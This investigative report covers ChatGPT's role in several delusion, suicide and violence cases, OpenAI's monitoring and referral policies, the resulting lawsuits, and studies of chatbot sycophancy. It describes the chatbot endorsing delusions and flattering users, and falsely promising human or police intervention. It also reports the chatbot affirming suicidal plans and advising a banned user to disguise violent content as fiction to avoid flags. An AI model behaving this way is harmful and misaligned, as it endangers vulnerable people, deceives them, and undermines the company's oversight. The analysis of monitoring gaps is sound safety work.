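This is the clearest failure in the case. Brooks identified himself, described the harm and supplied the evidence, so OpenAI did not have to rely on an uncertain threshold or search a large number of conversations to find him. He was out of danger from the delusion by then, so better handling of his report would mainly have helped him recover and alerted OpenAI to other users in the same position. Adler recommended that AI companies staff their support teams with people trained for such cases. OpenAI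 told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. Its statement did not mention the support desk.

### How an ideal reasoner can spiral

Brooks might have become deluded even if he had reasoned well or ChatGPT had not made things up. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests both possibilities with a mathematical model. Its simulated user updates her beliefs by exactly the right amount for each piece of evidence, given what she assumes about its source.

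The user wants to know whether a claim is true, and starts out giving it a 50% chance. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and tells her about one. Each piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer and otherwise points to the wrong one. An impartial chatbot picks a piece at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she stated, inventing it if necessary.

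Suppose the claim is false. Each piece of evidence for it multiplies her odds that it is true by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), and each piece against it divides them by 1.5. She needs only 12 more pieces for the claim than against it to go from 50% to 99% confidence, the level the researchers call a catastrophic spiral. If she had started 99% sure that the claim was false, she would need 23.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals were very rare. They became significantly more common when the chatbot flattered the user in 10% of rounds. When it flattered the user in every round, half of all simulated users became almost certain of the falsehood. The user voices a slight leaning, the chatbot confirms it, and she is then more likely to voice it again, even though the model includes no intent to deceive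 her.

The researchers then barred the chatbot from inventing evidence. Spirals became less common, but the risk still rose with sycophancy because the chatbot could choose which true evidence to present. In the model, when the user voices the false belief, an impartial chatbot gives her evidence for it 40% of the time. A sycophantic but truthful chatbot can choose between two pieces of evidence, and at least one of them supports her 64% of the time. If it flatters her in every round, the evidence tends on average to bring her back to the truth as long as her confidence in the falsehood is below about 71%. Above that level, it tends to push her further away, although every statement is accurate.

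Warning the user also helped only partly. In this version, she knows that the chatbot may flatter her and estimates how often it does as the conversation goes on. Extreme sycophancy became less effective because she could detect it, but moderate sycophancy still raised the risk. For a warned user, a chatbot that flattered with selected truths was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. Brooks similarly came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him, but he kept spiralling.

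The model leaves out most of what happened to Brooks. It doesn't represent exhaustion, isolation or excitement, and its simulated user has no friends to ask and no source of information except the chatbot. The researchers treat this user as an upper limit on how well people can resist, but real people have defences that she lacks, such as ignoring a chatbot that praises them too much. They also seldom start out believing there is a 50% chance that they have overturned mathematics. The simulation can show that sycophancy is enough to produce a spiral under these assumptions, but not how often it does so in real life.

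Monitoring that checks only whether replies are true would miss a chatbot that flatters users with true statements, because the fault lies in which facts the chatbot selects. To detect this, a company would have to measure whether the chatbot's support follows the user's opinion. It could replay a conversation with the user's view reversed and check whether the chatbot endorses that view too. Adler's measure of unwavering agreement is a cruder version of this test, since it counts how often the chatbot sides with the user without testing whether it would have sided with the opposite view.

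## Four adult ChatGPT users who died in 2025

Allan Brooks recovered and could report what had happened to him. Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking, Alice Carrier and Austin Gordon, aged 23 to 40, had also confided in ChatGPT for months. They died by suicide between July and November 2025. Their families have sued OpenAI. The claims in those suits are allegations, though CNN reporters read many of Shamblin's chats themselves.

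### Zane Shamblin

Shamblin, a 23-year-old in Texas, finished a master's degree in May 2025. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera, in *You’re not rushing. You’re just ready*, reviewed nearly 70 pages of his last conversation with ChatGPT and excerpts from thousands of earlier pages. He began using ChatGPT in October 2023 with a maths problem. When he asked a month later how it was going, ChatGPT replied that it was a computer program and had no feelings. By the end of 2024 it was writing to him in slang, and he and ChatGPT later exchanged "I love you". In the summer of 2025 he told it that he used AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day, a span of 16 hours, which is longer than Brooks's daily average.

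Shamblin first hinted at suicidal thoughts on 2 June 2025. ChatGPT wrote a long, approving reply that recommended a crisis line only deep in the text. Two weeks later, his father saw from the location of Shamblin's phone that his son had not left his apartment for days, and asked the police to check on him. Officers broke down the door on 17 June. Shamblin said he had not heard them knock because of his headphones, and phoned his parents to apologise, which was the last time they spoke to him. The next day he asked ChatGPT how soon he should answer his parents' texts, and it told him that he didn't owe them "immediacy".

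The officers found a young man who was alive and had a plausible explanation. The visit might have gone differently if they had known that he had raised suicide with ChatGPT fifteen days earlier. His parents did not know either, and discovered the chats two months after his death.

In early July, after Shamblin wrote about not wanting to exist, ChatGPT replied that it was "letting a human take over from here" and that this person was trained to support him. When he asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT said it could not and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy".

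His last conversation began just before midnight on 24 July and lasted more than four hours. He wrote plainly that he was going to kill himself that night and kept ChatGPT informed of how close he was. It mostly affirmed what he said, though it occasionally suggested he could change his mind. Near the end he sent four versions of the same farewell. ChatGPT answered the first with affection and the second with another promise that a human would take over. After the third it gave him a crisis line number, for the first time that night, and it answered the fourth with praise.

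Whatever safeguard produced the second and third replies did not stay on. If it had, ChatGPT would not have sent the last reply. The danger was easy to detect because Shamblin stated his intent explicitly. Responding in time would have been harder, because a staff member would have had to read the chat and act in the middle of the night. A weekly review of flagged accounts would have been too slow to help during those four hours, but it could have found him in June or early July.

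OpenAI told CNN that the situation was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that it was reviewing the filings. It said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to recognise distress better and guide people towards real-world support.

### Joshua Enneking

Enneking, a 26-year-old from Florida, died in August 2025. In *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, his lawyers at Tech Justice Law describe months of conversations in which GPT-4o agreed that suicide was his only way out and helped him plan it.

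Unlike Shamblin, he asked in advance what kinds of messages would lead to a "human review", according to Daily Citizen, a website of the Christian organisation Focus on the Family. His lawyers say ChatGPT told him that the company would escalate detailed, imminent plans to the police. They allege that he spent hours giving ChatGPT those details on the day he died, and that nobody came.

The lawyers call this a clear cry for help, and theirs is the more likely interpretation. He shared details he had just learned would summon the police, which someone trying to avoid them would have withheld. His question about what triggers a review could, on its own, also have come from wanting to avoid one, and the complete transcript could change this interpretation.

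ChatGPT's answer contradicted OpenAI's policy of not referring self-harm cases to the police, which the company set out in the month Enneking died. OpenAI had staff who reviewed threats of violence against others, so his lawyers' claim that there was "no human review system" is too broad. But the company described no such review for users who were a danger only to themselves.

Enneking's question about what makes a human read the conversation was itself a warning sign. Few people who are merely curious about suicide or writing about it would ask that, and fewer still would later provide exactly what the answer said was required. His mother sued on the same day as Shamblin's parents, and OpenAI responded to that day's suits with its statement about "today's filings."

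### Alice Carrier

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died on 2 July 2025. Her mother, Kristie, sued OpenAI in June 2026. In the complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), Kristie says Alice had borderline personality disorder, which makes emotions and relationships unstable, and began using ChatGPT in November 2023 for computer problems.

In March 2024 Alice asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT suggested a trusted person, a crisis line, therapy and a safety plan. When she wrote that she wanted to die, it told her to call emergency services or a crisis line. Her mother accepts that its replies remained appropriate throughout 2024. GPT-4o had been the default model since May 2024, so its launch alone cannot explain why the replies later changed.

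The lawyers blame later updates, especially the one in late April 2025, for making ChatGPT's tone more servile. But their first example, in which ChatGPT took Alice's side against her girlfriend's mother, dates from 21 April, three days before OpenAI began releasing that update, HH. ChatGPT's default was then GG, which OpenAI restored a week later as the more balanced version.

On 1 June Alice wrote that she was "pondering different ways" to kill herself. ChatGPT replied that she needed someone to sit with her in the darkness, and offered to be "that person". A month later, after an argument with her partner, she wrote that she did not know if she wanted to make it through the night. When ChatGPT suggested a crisis line during these conversations, she answered that crisis lines only call the police or hang up. It agreed that calling one could "feel downright dangerous" and wrote, "So I'm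 not going to push that. Not tonight." On the evening of 1 July it gave her a crisis number and urged her to contact someone, but it also kept inviting her to go on talking. The next day a friend set out to visit her but had trouble with her bus pass. Alice told her not to come because she did not want to inconvenience her.

Reuters' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter’s suicide* (2026) reported the claim that she disclosed suicidal thoughts "more than a dozen" times and that OpenAI's systems never flagged these disclosures for human review. The complaint counts about 41 between January 2024 and July 2025 but doesn't explain how the lawyers counted them. It also alleges that OpenAI never blocked or ended a conversation with her. Anyone with her chat logs can check this, because a blocked reply would be visible, but the logs don't show whether software flagged a message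 or an employee opened her account. The claim that no disclosure was flagged for human review is therefore an inference from the lack of intervention, though OpenAI's stated policy makes it a reasonable one.

Forty-one disclosures in 18 months is about two a month, far fewer than the hundreds of flags in Adam Raine's seven months. A rule requiring ten flags a week would probably not have identified Alice until her last days, if at all. She would have stood out more in a system that gave extra weight to particular statements, such as her report of a past attempt, or that compared her June messages with her earlier ones.

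ChatGPT titles conversations automatically, and it called one of Alice's conversations on 1 July "Trying Again Together". The lawyers quote this as evidence of the product's indifference, since she had been writing about another suicide attempt. The title also shows how little a short summary can tell someone monitoring chats. A reviewer would have had to open the conversation to know it was about suicide, because the title would also suit a chat about a couple getting back together, and Alice wrote a great deal about her relationship.

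### Austin Gordon

Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died in early November 2025, more than two months after OpenAI publicly promised to handle distress better. He had started using ChatGPT in early 2023, mainly for silly stories and jokes to share with his partner, Megan Jones. 404 Media's *Tell Everyone* describes how ChatGPT's tone changed. On Valentine's Day 2024, he told it that he loved it, to see how it would respond, and it wrote, "I appreciate you too." By 2025, it answered, "I love you too."

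His mother, Stephanie Gray, alleges that he became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in late 2024. He was struggling after a breakup, and was in therapy and taking medication when the conversations began to worsen. In October 2025, ChatGPT reinterpreted *Goodnight Moon*, his favourite childhood book, as a comforting lesson about death, according to Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide*. Gray says he had told ChatGPT that he did not want to die. She also says he knew about Adam Raine's death and worried that ChatGPT was manipulating him.

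A classifier looking for suicidal intent would have had trouble flagging this conversation, because Gordon denied wanting to die and the subject was a picture book. The danger was mostly in ChatGPT's replies, which Gray says presented the end of life as peaceful and beautiful. Running OpenAI's public moderation tool on those replies might have flagged the more explicit ones as promoting self-harm.

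Gordon was using GPT-4o, which by then was no longer the default model but remained available to paying subscribers. OpenAI told CNN that its early October update was to the default model, so his death is weak evidence about whether the update worked. His death does point to a gap in OpenAI's approach, because the people who made the effort to keep GPT-4o included those most attached to it, and improving the default did nothing for them.

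OpenAI also said that it had begun redirecting "sensitive conversations" to safer models, which might have affected his chats. If this applied to GPT-4o users, either the software did not classify a discussion of *Goodnight Moon* as sensitive, or a safer model wrote some of the replies his mother complains about. OpenAI's records would show which model wrote each reply.

Gray sued in January 2026. OpenAI told CBS News that Gordon's death was a "very tragic situation" and that it had continued to improve ChatGPT's training with the help of clinicians (*ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*).

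### Promises that a person would step in

ChatGPT told Shamblin twice that a human was taking over, and told Enneking that the police would learn of an imminent plan. It had made a similar false claim to Brooks in May. The Shamblins' lawyers say the handover to a human does not appear to exist.

If ChatGPT was right that the promise to Shamblin appeared automatically, OpenAI had written a standard reply offering a service it did not have, and its software had classified his case as severe enough to send it. But chatbots' accounts of their own workings are unreliable. The July message was entirely in lower case, like the slang ChatGPT used with Shamblin, whereas a standard company message would probably have had capital letters. This suggests that the model composed it, imitating the language of a crisis service. In that case OpenAI had no standard message to delete, and would have had to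 train the model not to make such promises, or filter them out.

The origin may matter less in court. Carrier's lawyers cite a California law that bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that a false promise did not contribute to a death. That argument is easier to make about Shamblin, who had learned in July that the promise was false, than about Enneking, who seems to have acted on what ChatGPT told him.

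ChatGPT did not promise Carrier contact with a human but offered itself as the person she needed, which may also have made other help seem unnecessary. In Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), about the death of another user, Sophie Rottenberg, an expert from the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health says that someone who intends to die by suicide needs a human trained to assess the risk and connect them with care. None of the four reached such a person through ChatGPT, except perhaps by calling a crisis line it had recommended. Gordon already had a therapist, but the therapist would have known only what he chose to share.

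### The privacy of adults in crisis

The teenagers' parents were the obvious people to warn, but an adult has no such default contact. Shamblin's parents were desperate to hear from him, but he had chosen to cut them off, and OpenAI would have overridden that choice by passing on his messages. Carrier had people who cared about her, but much of her distress was about her partner. A stranger at OpenAI could not easily have known whom to call.

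Adults also have a stronger claim to privacy. Many people think about suicide without acting on it, and some can discuss it only because they believe nobody will find out. Carrier distrusted crisis lines because they might call the police. If she had known that ChatGPT could do the same, she might have written nothing, and OpenAI would have had no signal. Enneking apparently wanted the police to come. A fixed rule about calling the police would have failed one of them, which is a good reason to let users choose a contact in advance, as OpenAI's later trusted-contact feature does.

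The case for privacy weakens as the danger becomes more certain. Shamblin was counting down to his death on his last night, and keeping that secret protected very little compared with his life. Calling the police about Gordon, who denied wanting to die, would have been much harder to justify. OpenAI's policy did not make this distinction and kept even imminent suicides from the police.

In October 2025 Altman wrote that ChatGPT would treat "adult users like adults" but treat people in a mental health crisis very differently. To do that, OpenAI has to decide which adults are in crisis, and a wrong decision could expose someone's private thoughts to relatives or the police.

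Even a justified intervention can fail for practical reasons. Emergency services need to know where the user is, and Shamblin was in his car, away from any billing address. Carrier was in a different country from the company. Asking for a location might have worked with Enneking, but probably wouldn't work with someone determined to avoid help.

Shamblin's parents and Gordon's mother want the courts to make OpenAI notify emergency contacts when users express suicidal thoughts, and automatically end conversations about suicide. These measures could conflict, because a user may write nothing more once ChatGPT ends a conversation, and a reviewer would then lack the messages that would show whether the danger is growing. OpenAI would also need a threshold for notifying contacts. Carrier first asked for help with suicidal thoughts in March 2024, sixteen months before she died, and an immediate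 alert to her family might have discouraged her from asking again.

### The lawsuits and what they have revealed

The Shamblin and Enneking families were among seven plaintiffs who sued OpenAI on 6 November 2025. The Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the firms involved, named the others as the families of Amaurie Lacey, 17, and Joe Ceccanti, 48, who also died by suicide, and three survivors, Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden. The Shamblins were the first to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter, according to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. The accusation supports their civil claim that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a criminal law, and is not a criminal charge.

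In February 2026, a court order brought together 12 California cases, including those over Shamblin, Enneking and Gordon. The lawyers who petitioned for the order estimated that the first eight cases would require terabytes of records and testimony from at least 20 company personnel (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). Reuters counted 18 similar suits in California when Kristie Carrier sued in June. By 1 December, the coordinated proceeding had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal, a local news site.

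Florida has also sued OpenAI, filing *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida vs. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) on 1 June. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued the company in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people. A claim about misleading marketing does not require proof that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It could also make OpenAI's monitoring records relevant, since they would help show whether its safeguards matched its public statements.

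As of early December 2026, no public ruling or disclosure in these cases had revealed how OpenAI handled self-harm flags internally. The most specific account of a flag comes from a suit about danger to other people. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman alleges OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team reviewed and restored it the next day. If she is right, OpenAI could get a flagged account to a human reviewer within about a day, though the reviewer could still decide wrongly. By comparison, Shamblin lived more than seven weeks after he first hinted at suicide.

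## Threats to others: Stein-Erik Soelberg and the account banned in June 2025

OpenAI employed people to review conversations in which a user seemed to threaten others, so its monitoring should have worked best in such cases. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025, and no public evidence suggests that a reviewer saw his account. Reviewers did see Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, which OpenAI closed in June 2025 without telling the police. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

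### Soelberg's conversations

Soelberg, 56, had worked for Netscape, Yahoo and EarthLink but had been unemployed since 2021. After his divorce in 2018 he moved in with his mother, Suzanne Adams, who was 83 when she died. The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) draws on 72 pages of police reports and nearly 23 hours of video he posted online. The police reports begin in late 2018, years before ChatGPT was released, and describe alcoholism, suicide attempts and complaints that he had threatened to harm himself or others.

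Soelberg first posted about AI in October 2024, in videos comparing several chatbots. By May 2025 his conversations with ChatGPT were growing more delusional. He asked for help finding clues that someone had tapped his phone, and ChatGPT told him he was right to feel watched. It claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend and intelligence agencies in a restaurant receipt. In July he became suspicious of the new packaging on a bottle of vodka and asked whether he was crazy. ChatGPT replied that he was not, and that the bottle fitted a "covert, plausible-deniability style kill attempt". It also gave him a "clinical cognitive profile" that put his risk of delusion "near zero". He had requested the profile because, like Allan Brooks, he made the mistake of turning to ChatGPT for an objective opinion.

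He came to suspect his mother too. He distrusted a printer they shared because it blinked when he walked past, and she got angry when he switched it off. ChatGPT told him her reaction was "aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset". It suggested moving the printer to another room and recording the time, words and intensity of her response. When he wrote that she and a friend had tried to poison him through the air vents of his car, ChatGPT said it believed him.

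Unlike most people in a delusional spiral, Soelberg published his conversations. In July he uploaded more than 60 videos to Instagram and YouTube, most showing his chats. OpenAI's investigators had traced propaganda accounts from public comments, so they could probably have found his account if someone had sent them the videos. The Journal does not mention anyone doing so. His family knew that his mental health was declining but not how much he relied on ChatGPT, and his son found the videos after the deaths, according to Storyboard18's *US lawsuit links ChatGPT to fatal shooting, sparks debate on AI accountability*.

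The police knew that people had complained about Soelberg's threats, and OpenAI had stored his accusations against his mother, Adams. She had told friends she wanted him to move out, but her estate says she did not know ChatGPT was telling him she was dangerous. She and Soelberg died on 3 August, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). Police found them two days later, after a neighbour asked for a welfare check.

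### Why talk of persecution need not look like a threat

*OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the public chats contain no specific conversation about Soelberg killing himself or his mother. In the published excerpts, he describes himself as the victim. Someone with a real stalker might also write that a relative is spying on him or trying to poison him. Software that looks for users planning violence would probably not flag such a message. A moderation classifier might have flagged the words "kill attempt" as violent content, but it would also flag many crime novels for the same reason.

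A reviewer could have recognised the danger only by asking whom the user blamed, whether he could reach that person, and whether his evidence made sense. Soelberg blamed his mother, whom he lived with, and cited a printer and a receipt as evidence. ChatGPT's replies were a clearer signal than his own messages. Software could search for replies in which the chatbot agrees that a relative is trying to kill the user. Some of those users would be telling the truth, so a person would still have to read the conversations.

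Calling the police because of such beliefs alone would have been hard to justify, since most people who feel persecuted never attack anyone. It could also have made matters worse. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg that police officers were among the agents working against him, so a visit might have seemed to confirm the claim. Stopping ChatGPT from endorsing his accusations would have been much less risky.

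Soelberg's last conversations may have been more explicit. The estate says OpenAI has declined to hand over the full chat history, and Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* reports that lawyers are still seeking the transcripts from the days before the killing. If he described a plan in them, OpenAI missed the kind of threat its reviewers were supposed to handle.

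### Two lawsuits over the deaths in Greenwich

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft on 11 December 2025, in the first lawsuit to link a chatbot to a homicide. The bank alleges that ChatGPT never suggested that Soelberg speak to a mental health professional, whereas OpenAI had told the Journal that it had encouraged him to contact outside professionals. The Journal found that ChatGPT did suggest emergency services in the public chats, but for the alleged poisoning. That advice might have put him in touch with someone who could help, but it also treated the poisoning as real.

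OpenAI did not address the merits of the bank's allegations. It said it would review the filings and was continuing to improve how ChatGPT recognises distress and calms conversations down.

Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court on 29 December. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause that case while the bank's proceeded in state court. Daily Journal (2026) explains that the bank's case centres on the killing of Adams and the federal case on Soelberg's suicide. OpenAI's policy in August 2025 similarly had different rules for danger to others and danger to oneself. Soelberg was a danger to both himself and others, and he had told ChatGPT that they would be "together in another life".

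### OpenAI's rule on calling the police

OpenAI published its policy on 26 August 2025, after the Journal had contacted it about Soelberg. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. It wrote only that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else.

Al-Sibai wrote for Futurism that even this limited rule angered people who learned that OpenAI was scanning their chats and might report them. Their objection has some merit, because a lower threshold would expose more people who were only venting or writing fiction.

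### The account OpenAI closed in June 2025

OpenAI had put Van Rootselaar's account through a similar process two months before it published the policy. Over several days in June 2025 she described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Systems that search for "misuses of our models in furtherance of violent activities" flagged the account, OpenAI said in The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police.

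O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to a Canadian minister that human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

The plaintiffs dispute this. One complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that the safety team urged managers to notify the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that the reviewers concluded the user posed a credible risk and that OpenAI's leaders rejected their recommendation, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Thirty people who were at the school during the shooting allege that public relations officials overruled the safety team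 (MLex's *OpenAI puts image over safety, new lawsuits contend in Canadian mass shooting*, 2026). News reports also differ on who decided not to notify the authorities. Fortune (2026) attributes the decision to the staff who debated it, while Mother Jones (2026) attributes it to company leaders. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI's monitoring identified the threat, and the failure was in the decision not to report it.

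In either version, several people at OpenAI considered what to do about her, which is not known to have happened for Soelberg or Adam Raine. OpenAI had software that searched for violent plans, reviewers who read what it found, and a rule for involving the police. This process led to a decision for which Altman apologised in April 2026, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". DW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

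It is harder to judge whether the threshold was unreasonable at the time. The lawyers suing OpenAI claim it kept quiet because reporting one such account would have meant reporting thousands, according to *Canada kiện OpenAI vì không báo cáo dấu hiệu vụ thảm sát*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. If there were thousands, nearly all of those users were false positives, and the police would have struggled to tell which few were dangerous. But OpenAI presumably did not have a dozen employees debate every account it banned, so this one probably stood out.

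### What the ban did

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI had her name, email address, internet addresses and approximate location for both accounts, which would have given it a good deal of information to connect them.

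The ban had also shown her that OpenAI was watching. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* summarizes a September 2026 Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised her, on the second account, to present violent scenarios as fictional to avoid another flag. The ban may therefore have made her harder to monitor. Leaving the first account open would have been risky too, because ChatGPT might have kept encouraging her fantasies. OpenAI could have both banned her and told the police. British Columbia points out that the company's privacy policy in June 2025 allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public.

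Van Rootselaar had also told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health, according to a judge's summary of the case. The August policy offered only a ban for a troubled teenager whose messages broke the rules but fell short of the threshold for referral to police, and no further step, such as contacting a parent. The remedies were designed for rule-breakers, so the company closed her account without warning anyone outside.

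A referral might not have prevented the attack, because police would have learned about her messages eight months beforehand, when she may not yet have had a plan. Soelberg's long police record shows that officers can know about someone for years without being able to stop a killing. But with a warning, people in British Columbia could have compared her messages with what they already knew about her.

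### Changes to the referral rule

In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria several months earlier. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for reviewers to judge that violence might be imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. That is easy to claim in hindsight, but the change does address the reason the company gave for not referring the account. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds its software uses.

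OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, states that the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, whereas the August policy said only that it "may" do so. Reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and a ban can extend to the user's other accounts. For self-harm, OpenAI later added a human review that can lead to a message to a contact the user has chosen.

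The looser criteria would probably have helped less in Soelberg's case. They apply only after an account reaches a reviewer, and software looking for violent plans might never have flagged a man who wrote about other people's plots against him. Examining behaviour over time could help, provided the software also checks the chatbot's replies and treats repeated accusations against a relative as a reason for review.

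### The order to release the chats

Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge in April 2026, and the province and the local school district later also sued. OpenAI wants the cases moved to Canada, arguing that a California court cannot compel evidence from the relevant police officers, mental health providers and school officials (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). In September, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its policies and its conversations with the shooter, and the company asked a court there to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

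OpenAI also tried to keep the chats in the California court file secret. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of them. The company had cited the continuing police investigation, a US law on stored communications and privacy in British Columbia (Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026)). Corley noted that no Canadian authority had asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She found that OpenAI had not shown the US law applied to ChatGPT. She allowed only narrow redactions, mainly of advice about making weapons, and called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" when the press had already published many of the chats (CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026)).

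The plaintiffs must file the less redacted complaints by 8 December. If these quote the messages from June 2025, readers can judge whether OpenAI had reason to conclude that they showed no imminent plan. To learn what the reviewers recommended and who rejected it, the plaintiffs will need OpenAI's internal records.

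## The chat logs of 19 users with delusions

Most of the conversations in these lawsuits are still sealed or public only in excerpts chosen by lawyers. For a study published in March 2026, Moore and colleagues obtained logs from 19 people who had gone through delusional spirals. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Steven Adler had analysed one transcript, but with logs from 19 people, the researchers could see which warning signs recurred across users and which were rare.

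### How the researchers obtained and labelled the logs

The researchers collected some of the logs through an online survey, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such people, and Allan Brooks helped find participants. Only four participants gave their age and gender. They were three men and a woman, aged between 30 and 55.

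Nine of the 19 users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine discussed the chatbot as a conscious being. One started by writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love with it. Another believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and that its employees had to be killed. This person died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

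The logs range from 125 to 121,415 messages, and the two longest contain 48% of all messages. To keep the two heaviest users from determining the results, the researchers calculated most rates for each person and then averaged them.

The team, which included a psychiatrist, wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as express romantic interest. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read every message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fit on a scale of 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match, but codes about harm required at least 9.

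To check Gemini's labels, three people judged each of 560 messages, and Gemini agreed with the majority on 77.9%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.566, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The human judges agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.613 on a similar measure, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the codes themselves.

Gemini's main error was marking too many messages. Half of the test messages were chosen at random, and Gemini marked 49 of those 280 as matches. The human majority accepted 19 of the 49 and found six others that Gemini had missed. Gemini therefore marked about twice as many messages as people did, so some of the study's rates are probably too high. The problem varies by code. Across the whole test, people accepted 13 of the 14 messages that Gemini marked as the chatbot claiming to be sentient, but only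 four of the 13 it marked as claiming grand significance for the user or his ideas.

### Common and rare signals

Gemini labelled the messages counted in the table, and the researchers confirmed the last two counts by hand. The percentages are averages across the 19 users.

| Signal | Written by | Messages | Share of that side's messages | Users with at least five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise or encouragement | Chatbot | 134,628 | 65% | 19 |
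| Endorsing a delusion | Chatbot | 59,822 | 29.4% | 19 |
| Claiming or implying sentience | Chatbot | 50,613 | 21.2% | 18 |
| Delusional thinking | User | 27,677 | 15.5% | 18 |
| Feeling isolated | User | 3,534 | 1.6% | 16 |
| Violent thoughts | User | 82 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Suicidal thoughts | User | 69 | under 0.1% | 3 |

The researchers grouped five codes, including praise, as sycophancy. The share of chatbot messages with at least one of these codes is given as more than 80% in the paper's introduction, but as more than 70% in its chart and in Moore and colleagues' online summary.

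The 69 suicidal messages are about one in 5,700 of all messages, or one in 2,600 of those the users wrote. Users wrote 400 times as many delusional messages. A self-harm classifier would have given a company some reason to look at three of these users, but little or no reason to look at the other 16.

The count of 69 suicidal messages is a minimum. Two researchers read all 81 messages that Gemini had marked as suicidal and rejected 12, but they did not search the other messages for ones it had missed. The code also required an explicit statement of present or future intent, so a message like Sewell Setzer's last one, that he was coming home, would not have counted.

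Self-harm came up more often in the chatbot's replies than in the users' messages. Gemini labelled 475 replies as discouraging self-harm, and ten users received at least five of them. People checked ten of these labels and accepted only seven, so some are wrong. Still, the chatbot seems to have responded to distress that the strict definition of a suicidal message left out. In Adam Raine's case, too, ChatGPT mentioned suicide far more often than he did.

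The logs contained many signs of delusion, but like Brooks's messages, they didn't fit any moderation or abuse category. The chatbots endorsed delusions in about twice as many messages as the users did, so a company that scanned only users' messages would have missed most of the evidence.

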